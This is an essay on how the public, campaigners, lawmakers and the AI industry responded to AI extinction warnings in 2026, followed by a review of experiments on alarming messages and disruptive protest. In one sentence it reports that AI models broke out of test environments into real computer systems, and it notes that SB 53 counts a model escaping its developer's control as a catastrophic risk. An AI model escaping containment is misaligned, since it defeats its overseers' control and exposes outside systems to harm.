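Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone before the decade ended. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that senior people soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet.

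The post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. The message could explain this difference only if the three men said different things.

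Leike's post was milder than Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls them "nearly identical". Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon said that everyone might die, and said when. Coxon's blunter message did better, as Soares would have predicted.

Another change was that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). These incidents may have given the extinction warning a little of the support that the Antarctic measurements gave the ozone forecast. Hinton's case supports this reading. He was far better known than Coxon when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, but no model had yet escaped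 from a test environment.

Lichtenberg gives two more explanations. The public had already turned against data centres, and people may have been copying one another. He cites the "availability cascade", described by the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right.

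Coxon wanted Common Dreams readers and others to understand that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could safely build AI that outperforms people. An ordinary reader can't bring about either, whereas people who worried about the ozone layer in 1975 could buy a roll-on deodorant instead of an aerosol. An AI reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

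Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

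### The companies ask to slow down

In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing.

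The companies have done much less on their own. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The same day OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Each company has a reason to want limits that also bind its rivals, as DuPont did in 1986, but nobody has yet written a treaty to set them.

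Campaigners have begun to use the companies' warnings against them. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. Six days later the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected, according to The Next Web, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Some of them fear extinction and others want AI to advance faster, but they agreed in criticising Anthropic's conduct.

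### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most advanced models. Two people attended its first British protest, in 2023, according to one of them (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen.

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak turnout at about 300, as did the organisers, who had an incentive to overstate it. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer's memory of "thousands of other people", in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), is therefore almost certainly wrong. PauseAI's speakers talked about existential risk, but many of the marchers had come because of other concerns, such as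 data centres' use of water or software that copies illustrators' work.

PauseAI (2026) promoted the march with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, suggests that this is too high. The median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 per cent, though that question did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence.

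Within days of Coxon's resignation, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch. About a thousand people, most of them young, marched on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. That was about three times as many as in February, but at most a twentieth of the number who had signed up, and some of the marchers were probably not new recruits.

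Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched along much the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, and did not mention extinction. The march drew hundreds, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). This pair of marches does not support many strategists' assumption that more immediate harms draw bigger crowds. But it is weak evidence either way, since PauseAI could call on its new members and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight.

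A few people have gone much further. In February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. One of them explained through a bullhorn that the company was building something "that they admit could kill us all". KQED noted that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described three men who began hunger strikes that September. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, sat outside Anthropic without eating for 30 days. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike at the same building.

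These protesters are unusual even among people who share their fears. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observes that the movement's sense of urgency is greater than its openness to drastic measures. This restraint may be tactically wise, but it makes some onlookers doubt that the fear is real.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI, is far larger. Polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that American opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in September, 64 per cent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity bills. Gallup and another pollster each found that at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their own area, more than object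 to a nuclear plant.

Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. The figure needs some caution because delayed projects may still go ahead, and because 10a Labs, an AI security company with an interest in the subject, runs the tracker. But two governors of different parties who had welcomed the industry, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved over the summer to pause or restrict it.

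Extinction warnings can't have started the turn in opinion, which came six months before Coxon resigned. People complain about bills, water and noise, much as the League of Women Voters in Idaho Falls complained about sewage and put up signs pointing to the outlet. Many of them have little patience for talk of superintelligence. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why activists on the two issues were so separate, and hearing the audience laugh at the question.

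Refusing a data centre does not make AI any safer if the company builds it in the next county. A refusal may slow the industry slightly by raising its costs, but the campaigners have not asked for limits on what the models can do.

### What became law

| Measure | Result | What its supporters mainly argued |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | National security, dangerous weapons, fraud and discrimination |
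| California's SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Weapons that could kill many people, and attacks on infrastructure |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Trump signed it in May 2025 | Harm to women and girls from fake sexual images |
| Removal of a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill | The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 in July 2025 | Children, musicians and the rights of states |
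| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Openness about disasters, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Similar, and the lack of any federal law |
| Sanders's pause on AI development | Proposed in September 2026, not law | Loss of control and extinction |

None of the measures that became law depended mainly on the claim that AI could kill everyone. SB 1047 was the bill that came closest to depending on that claim, because Hinton and other scientists who fear extinction supported it publicly. But the bill defined the harms it covered as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, talked about power grids and biological weapons.

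SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against such harms and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they failed. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size, when a small one used in a risky setting could be as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which asks for much less:

1. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a very large model must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks.
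2. It must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days.
3. It may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.
4. If it breaks the rules, it can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. One of the causes it lists is a model escaping its developer's control. The law therefore addresses the fear behind the extinction warnings, but only as one item in a reporting rule. Soares thought that SB 1047 failed because nobody had told politicians what it was for. SB 53 passed without a blunter explanation, which is some evidence against his view, although it passed partly because it demanded less than SB 1047 had.

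The governor negotiated a weaker RAISE Act that resembles SB 53, though it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The 99 to 1 vote removed a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House had passed the bill with the ban included, and Cruz led the effort to keep it in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a softer version, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and her state's musicians unprotected. By the time of the vote the ban was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it, so fewer senators had opposed it than the margin suggests. The vote was still the biggest defeat the AI industry had suffered in Congress, and the ban's opponents won with arguments about near-term harms.

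Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress by signing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, and Bill Gates was urging it to make one its top priority. But the House had voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish fake sexual images of real people. In Britain, PauseAI complained in February that the government had not even held a consultation.

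### The industry's money and the "doomer" label

The AI industry's countermovement began before the largest alarm. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. By comparison, the Global Climate Coalition spent tens of millions over more than a decade. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Coxon was still at work then, so the founders were reacting to state bills.

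David Sacks, until then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also launched a super PAC in the spring. The podcast he co-hosts has ties to Innovation Council Action, a group supporting Trump's AI policy that reportedly planned to spend at least $100 million on the midterm elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the super PACs accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would help Anthropic against its rivals.

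After Coxon's post, the attacks became much more frequent. The most detailed account is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Tyler Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, so he is a party to the dispute. He collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine rose sharply after 8 September. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". This movement tries to do good by calculation and paid for much of the early research on AI risk. Other posts tied AI safety to the "woke left". Many of the busiest accounts belonged to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and people close to the White House.

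Johnston shows that people with money at stake spread these attacks, but not that they planned them together. He chose the accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, and one would also expect a sudden rise in attacks from independent critics after a post with more than 100 million views. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry. Some of the accusations have a basis, since wealthy donors did pay for much of the campaign about AI risk, including videos by popular YouTube presenters. Eastman (2026) makes the charge in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on a conservative legal blog.

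The most serious development was Trump's post in September that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", the word he has long used for climate change. Republican voters followed him on climate, but by the autumn his party had not united behind his view of AI. Cruz was frightened, Abbott was restricting data centres and Bannon wanted superintelligence banned. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which found that the salience of AI rose more in a week than in the previous year. That finding measures attention to AI, not whether Republicans and Democrats were moving apart.

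### Sales pitch or warning

Some of the sharpest critics of the extinction warnings want more regulation of AI. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look powerful and their ordinary harms look small. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was more shocked by the replies of Anthropic's current staff than by Coxon's resignation.

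Coxon had expected the charge, and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it is no evidence about the executives, who still own their shares. However, a company that merely wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to choose words that plaintiffs can quote in court, or to have its head of alignment research announce that it has no plan.

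Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere but objects to how they present their warnings. Hubinger announced a one-in-ten chance of human extinction with an exclamation mark, in a tone that reminded Wennerberg of a fun fact about office hobbies. Another researcher buried a similar estimate in paragraphs of qualifications. Wennerberg writes that most people would be terrified if they believed such a thing, so they conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. Soares makes nearly the same complaint about embarrassed colleagues. But Carson's calm performance on CBS suggests that a panicking scientist would have problems too.

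Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that nobody should trust the AI industry's leaders to write the rules, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted strict regulation of both the harms that have already happened and future ones.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly held a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk, and a Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had also posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's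 public chat server.

PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Lehane had an obvious interest in saying so, but believing that a company is about to kill everyone can give someone a reason for violence, even if most people who believe it will reject that reason. One suspect is too few to show how often the belief leads to violence, and other things in his life may have contributed.

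The movement had already had to deal with violent language in 2025, when clips spread of John Sherman, the Center for AI Safety's new director of public engagement, saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

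Most of the people who cheered online for the attack on Altman's house were outsiders to the movement. Their jokes were more about rich men than superintelligence, and resembled those that followed the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people for shooting at the same house. The two suspects reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

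## Experiments on alarming messages and disruptive protest

Nobody can know how a milder version of Coxon's post would have done. Experimenters can get closer to an answer for other messages by randomly assigning some people to see an alarming message and others a calmer one. If the groups then behave differently, the cause is either the message or chance. The environmental campaigns left no such comparison. Most of these experiments, however, last only a few minutes and record what people say or click immediately afterwards.

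### Dire warnings about the climate

Two small American experiments helped spread the idea that frightening people about the climate backfires. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published them in 2011. They started from the finding that many people believe the world is basically just and that innocent people do not suffer without reason. A warning that climate change will ruin children's lives contradicts this belief, and the easiest way to keep the belief is to doubt the warning.

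In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming. Everyone read the same opening facts, but the article ended with catastrophe for half of the students and with possible solutions for the other half. The catastrophic ending made students with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical about warming, while the hopeful ending made students less sceptical whatever they believed about justice. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences, and half of the volunteers were given sentences about justice prevailing. All of them then watched videos that used children in danger to represent the threat of warming. The volunteers given the sentences about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

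With 45 people split into two groups of 22 or 23, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. Thirteen years later, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one message, or a passage from a literary text as a control, which put about 5,000 people in each group. One message presented facts about climate damage in the doom-and-gloom style of much news coverage.

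Everyone then answered questions about climate change and said whether they would use social media to share a fact about eating less meat. They could also do a dull task, searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each page they finished, up to eight, paid for one real tree.

| What the researchers measured | Most effective message | Difference from the control group |
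|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | One that made climate change feel closer | Up 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | Up 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | The gloomy message | Up 12.1 per cent |
| Pages of the tree task | None | The gloomy message and three others appeared to reduce it |

The gloomy message was therefore the best of the 11 at getting people to pass something on and among the worst at increasing tree planting. The second result is less certain, because the four messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent a long time on the survey may have just wanted to finish. When the researchers allowed for this, five messages increased tree planting, but the gloomy one did not.

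On average, the gloomy message did not reduce support for climate policies, and no other message clearly did. But it did reduce support among the people who most needed persuading, those who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. This somewhat resembles Feinberg and Willer's finding, although the 63-country study divided people by their belief in climate change rather than their belief in a just world.

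Planting a tree is a private act, but campaigners usually want people to do something political. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured three kinds of advocacy: whether people joined a climate group or promised to attend an event, whether they wrote to their representative in Congress, and whether they gave money. The researchers delivered the letters.

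The most consistently effective message was that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make people happier. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Its example of success was the campaign for the Inflation Reduction Act, though Congress has since repealed most of the act's tax credits. A message about Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions had no significant effect on any outcome measured. Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior researcher on both studies, told The Stanford Daily that she had long assumed "you would need to scare people into action", but that scaring people doesn't work for collective action (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026).

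Guilt is different from fear, though, and one of the most effective messages in the study was fairly alarming. It called on Americans to "fight against what is tainting our lands before it is too late", and asked them to write about whether the country's natural world should stay pure and sacred. The Stanford Daily reports that it persuaded even Republicans to donate and promise to divest. Muir had made much the same appeal for Hetch Hetchy. The study is therefore clearer evidence against blame and gloom than against urgency.

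Messages that were not mainly about disaster also did well in a separate comparison of 17 messages with 7,624 people. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) found that messages about social relevance did most to make people share articles and petitions. Messages that got people to think about the future did most to encourage a broad range of actions, from driving less to volunteering. But the study measured what people intended to do, and the paper acknowledges that effort, cost and forgetting can stop people from acting on their intentions.

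### Floods on Facebook

Extinction Rebellion, which has long used alarming messages, helped to run one of the few tests outside a survey. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) reports that researchers showed adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users within 30 kilometres of Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, inviting them to register interest in a local talk. Each advert used either an order ("don't stand by idly") or a polite request, with a picture of flooding, a protest or a varied group of people.

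The order did better than the request in all three cities, and it did best with the flood. This surprised the researchers, because people they had interviewed beforehand said a gentle, polite message would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* concludes that what people say they prefer is a poor guide to what they do. Shreedhar suggests that a polite request sounds wrong beside a picture of an emergency, so people stop believing in the emergency. Soares and Wennerberg criticize AI researchers who mention extinction in a cheerful tone for the same reason.

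The trial conflicts with the 63-country study less than it first appears to. Clicking on an advert takes about as much effort as sharing a post, and alarming messages increased both. Nobody recorded who attended the talks. The picture also showed a flood, which people in Britain have seen in their own towns, rather than the end of civilisation. Cardiff has a higher flood risk than the other two cities but produced fewer responses than Birmingham, so real danger was not enough by itself. Shreedhar thinks people must know about the risk and connect it to climate change before a picture of it will move them.

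### Which harms of AI move people

The most-quoted result on AI messages comes from a ranking exercise. In October 2025, the researchers behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. There were three messages on each theme. The method, called maximum difference scaling, works like this:

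1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picks the one that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would do least.
3. The respondent does this 15 times with different sets of four.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked each message as best and as worst.

In its simplest form, the score is

> score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

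Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences. Jobs ranked first, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

The method forces people to choose, so it reveals even small preferences but not how strong they are. Someone who would march in the streets over all four messages still has to call one the worst, and so does someone who would ignore all four. The study had no control group, so the scores cannot show whether any message made people more willing to act than no message at all. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and the people interviewed before the Facebook trial did that badly.

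With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also give a whole theme a bad score. The negative score for mental health came entirely from a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore". The weakness of the jobs theme was that people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but seldom thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

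*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three reasons why people might not respond to talk of extinction. They avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing views. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no effect.

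Nuclear war is a difficult case for all three reasons, because it also threatened everyone and had never happened on a large scale, yet millions of people campaigned against it. The researchers reply that people still remembered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the bombed cities of Europe when the television film *The Day After* frightened Americans in 1983. If they are right, the third reason matters most, and a serious accident with AI could change the ranking.

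### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test. In a trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms of AI, then measured how willing they were to act. It had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. On the lab's index, the environmental harms of AI scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

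The index seems to compare the harms with one another rather than report a percentage of people, since the top harm scores exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act on it, or that environmental harms produced seven times as many activists. Such an index could give the harms widely different scores even if between 24 and 30 per cent of each group had signed a petition. Willingness to act was not rare, since more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

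Extinction came last in both the trial and the American ranking. This is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two studies used different methods in different countries. The results agree less about what comes first. Jobs came first in America, but the researchers there did not include the environment among their six themes. In Britain, jobs came well behind the environment. Harm to relationships also did poorly in Britain, but the lab did not test it as a harm to children. Passing events matter too, since many participants wrote about child safety in the week when the scandal over sexual images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was at its height.

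Transformer reported that the lab also found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded that weapons were therefore the most likely cause of protest. But when the lab measured willingness to act, environmental harms came first. Part of the reason may be that residents can object to a data centre at a council meeting but have no comparable way to oppose an armed drone. Another may be that Britain already has large environmental organisations whose members are used to signing petitions.

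In an online experiment on AI's use of energy, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulating the technology and reduced support for subsidising it. Whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a warning's effect depends mainly on who gives it, though neither messenger worked for an AI company.

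### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings distract people from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about a range of dangers.

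The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Whatever they had read, people were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the claim that hearing about one danger makes people worry less about another. It does not address whether extinction displaces other subjects in legislatures and on front pages, which could still happen because time and space there are limited, even if readers can worry about both. The result is also some evidence against the view that people cannot take in warnings of extinction at all, since a few headlines were enough to raise their concern. The other experiments cast doubt on whether that concern leads to action.

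### How many people fear losing control of AI

Campaigners quote incompatible figures for public worry about AI escaping human control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says this worry has held steady at around 60 per cent, citing a 2023 British government survey and a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the paper's authors. Other advocates, citing the same foundation, say worry fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

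The fall is less trustworthy than the steady 60 per cent. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, but only in June 2025, and a single survey cannot measure a change over two years. The 67 per cent must therefore come from an earlier poll, and polls with different questions or countries can differ by 30 points even when nobody has changed their mind. The steady 60 per cent also relies on several polls, so it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. To establish a trend, pollsters would have to ask the same kind of sample the same question more than once. Until they do, the safest conclusion is that a large share of people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject, and that nobody has shown a collapse in concern.

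Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9 per cent would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 and pandemics with 37. Perhaps six in ten people will agree that losing control of AI worries them, but before the events of 2026 fewer than one in ten would name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. Agreement that a risk is worrying is therefore a poor guide to how readily it comes to mind.

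Many people worry about AI's more ordinary effects, and many act on that worry. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, a King's College London survey found that most British people expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent deliberately limit their use of AI, largely for privacy and security reasons. *UK Compass*, based on responses from 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

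All these surveys were done before Coxon resigned in September 2026, so they cannot show how his warning affected public opinion. Blue Rose Research found that attention to AI jumped in the following week, but Downs would have predicted a jump even if it was not going to last. Earlier internet searches are a reason not to assume that it will. In May 2023, when the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction, searches for "AI extinction" rose only briefly from a very low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news broke of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

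### The radical flank effect

Campaigners also send a message by what they do. If a few of them chain doors or block roads, they may discredit everyone who shares their cause or make the others look reasonable by comparison. This influence of a movement's most confrontational groups on support for its moderate ones is called the radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and another group in the same movement that used either ordinary methods or radical ones such as blocking traffic and damaging property. When the other group used radical methods, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands without radical methods did not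 have this effect.

The experiment isolates the comparison well but makes it unusually easy, because participants read about two clearly labelled groups, one after the other. Newspaper readers may never hear of the moderate group, or may assume that all environmentalists belong to a single group.

Just Stop Oil, a small British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, provided a real case. It blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In November 2022 its members climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after these protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and rose more among people who had become more aware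 of Just Stop Oil.

That is a small change, and the United Nations held its annual climate summit that week, which may have reminded people of Friends of the Earth. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because people who follow the news closely would have heard about both. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty review the research in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* and write that experiments support the effect, and that evidence from real events supports it "to a very small extent".

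### Did Just Stop Oil defeat its own purpose?

Berglund and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean when they call a protest counterproductive. It might turn the public against its demand or the wider movement, or it might lead the government to adopt worse policies or punish protesters more harshly. The researchers examined three years of newspaper coverage and a series of polls.

Just Stop Oil was extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023 its small actions received more coverage than a lawful climate march in London that was between a hundred and a thousand times the size of its largest protest. It was much worse at getting its message across. The newspapers' database filed most articles under civil unrest or crime, and almost as many under tennis as under climate change. Only about 14 per cent mentioned oil and gas licences. In April 2022 most articles quoted an activist,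 but by June 2023 only about half as many did, and the space went to politicians, businesses and annoyed members of the public. When the researchers questioned 250 people that July, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 7 per cent could say roughly what it wanted.

The coverage may still have helped put the demand on the agenda. Articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a rise in articles about Just Stop Oil. But in the months when the group received the most coverage, the articles focused on the group itself and did not bring more attention to the licences.

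Public concern about the climate hardly changed, although only 16 per cent of people viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. Opinion on the group's demand did change. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed one, but by July more opposed it. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it began. Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protests caused the shift, since hardly anyone knew what the protesters were asking for. Most of the change was among Conservative voters, whose government was then defending the licences as protection against dependence on Russia. However, ministers used the group to make that case, and one called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

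The protests most clearly harmed the protesters themselves. In a 2023 poll about disruptive protest in general, only 29 per cent of people wanted prison sentences for it. In a 2024 survey that asked about Just Stop Oil by name, a majority approved of its members' sentences, some of which were four or five years long. In March 2025 the group announced that it would stop its disruptive protests and said that it had won, because Labour was by then in power and had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. Labour might well have made the same promise without the protests.

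*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a more recent experiment on how reading about such protests affects people. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article on disruptive environmental protest over two years and selected 100 at random, with popular articles more likely to be chosen. They then compared 2,573 people who had each read one of the articles with 649 who had read none. The readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue, and the researchers describe the overall effects on public opinion as mixed but mainly positive. Because the articles were real and kept their hostile headlines, this is better evidence than a description written for an experiment. The increase in mentions of the environment fits the history of Just Stop Oil, and the mainly positive effects count against the claim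 that such protests usually turn people against the cause.

### From a survey to a campaign

Reading a message once is very different from living through a campaign, in which people hear the same thing for months from friends, newspapers and politicians. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* comes closer to a campaign. People who received moral arguments for climate action through an app carried out civic and political actions at a rate 34 per cent higher than people who did not. Most of these actions were modest, such as looking up information or talking to someone about the climate. People who received the arguments recorded at least one action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 days for the others. Repetition therefore seems to help, but eight weeks of it added about two days of activity. The experiment also had nobody arguing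 the other side, whereas the AI industry's super PACs now do.

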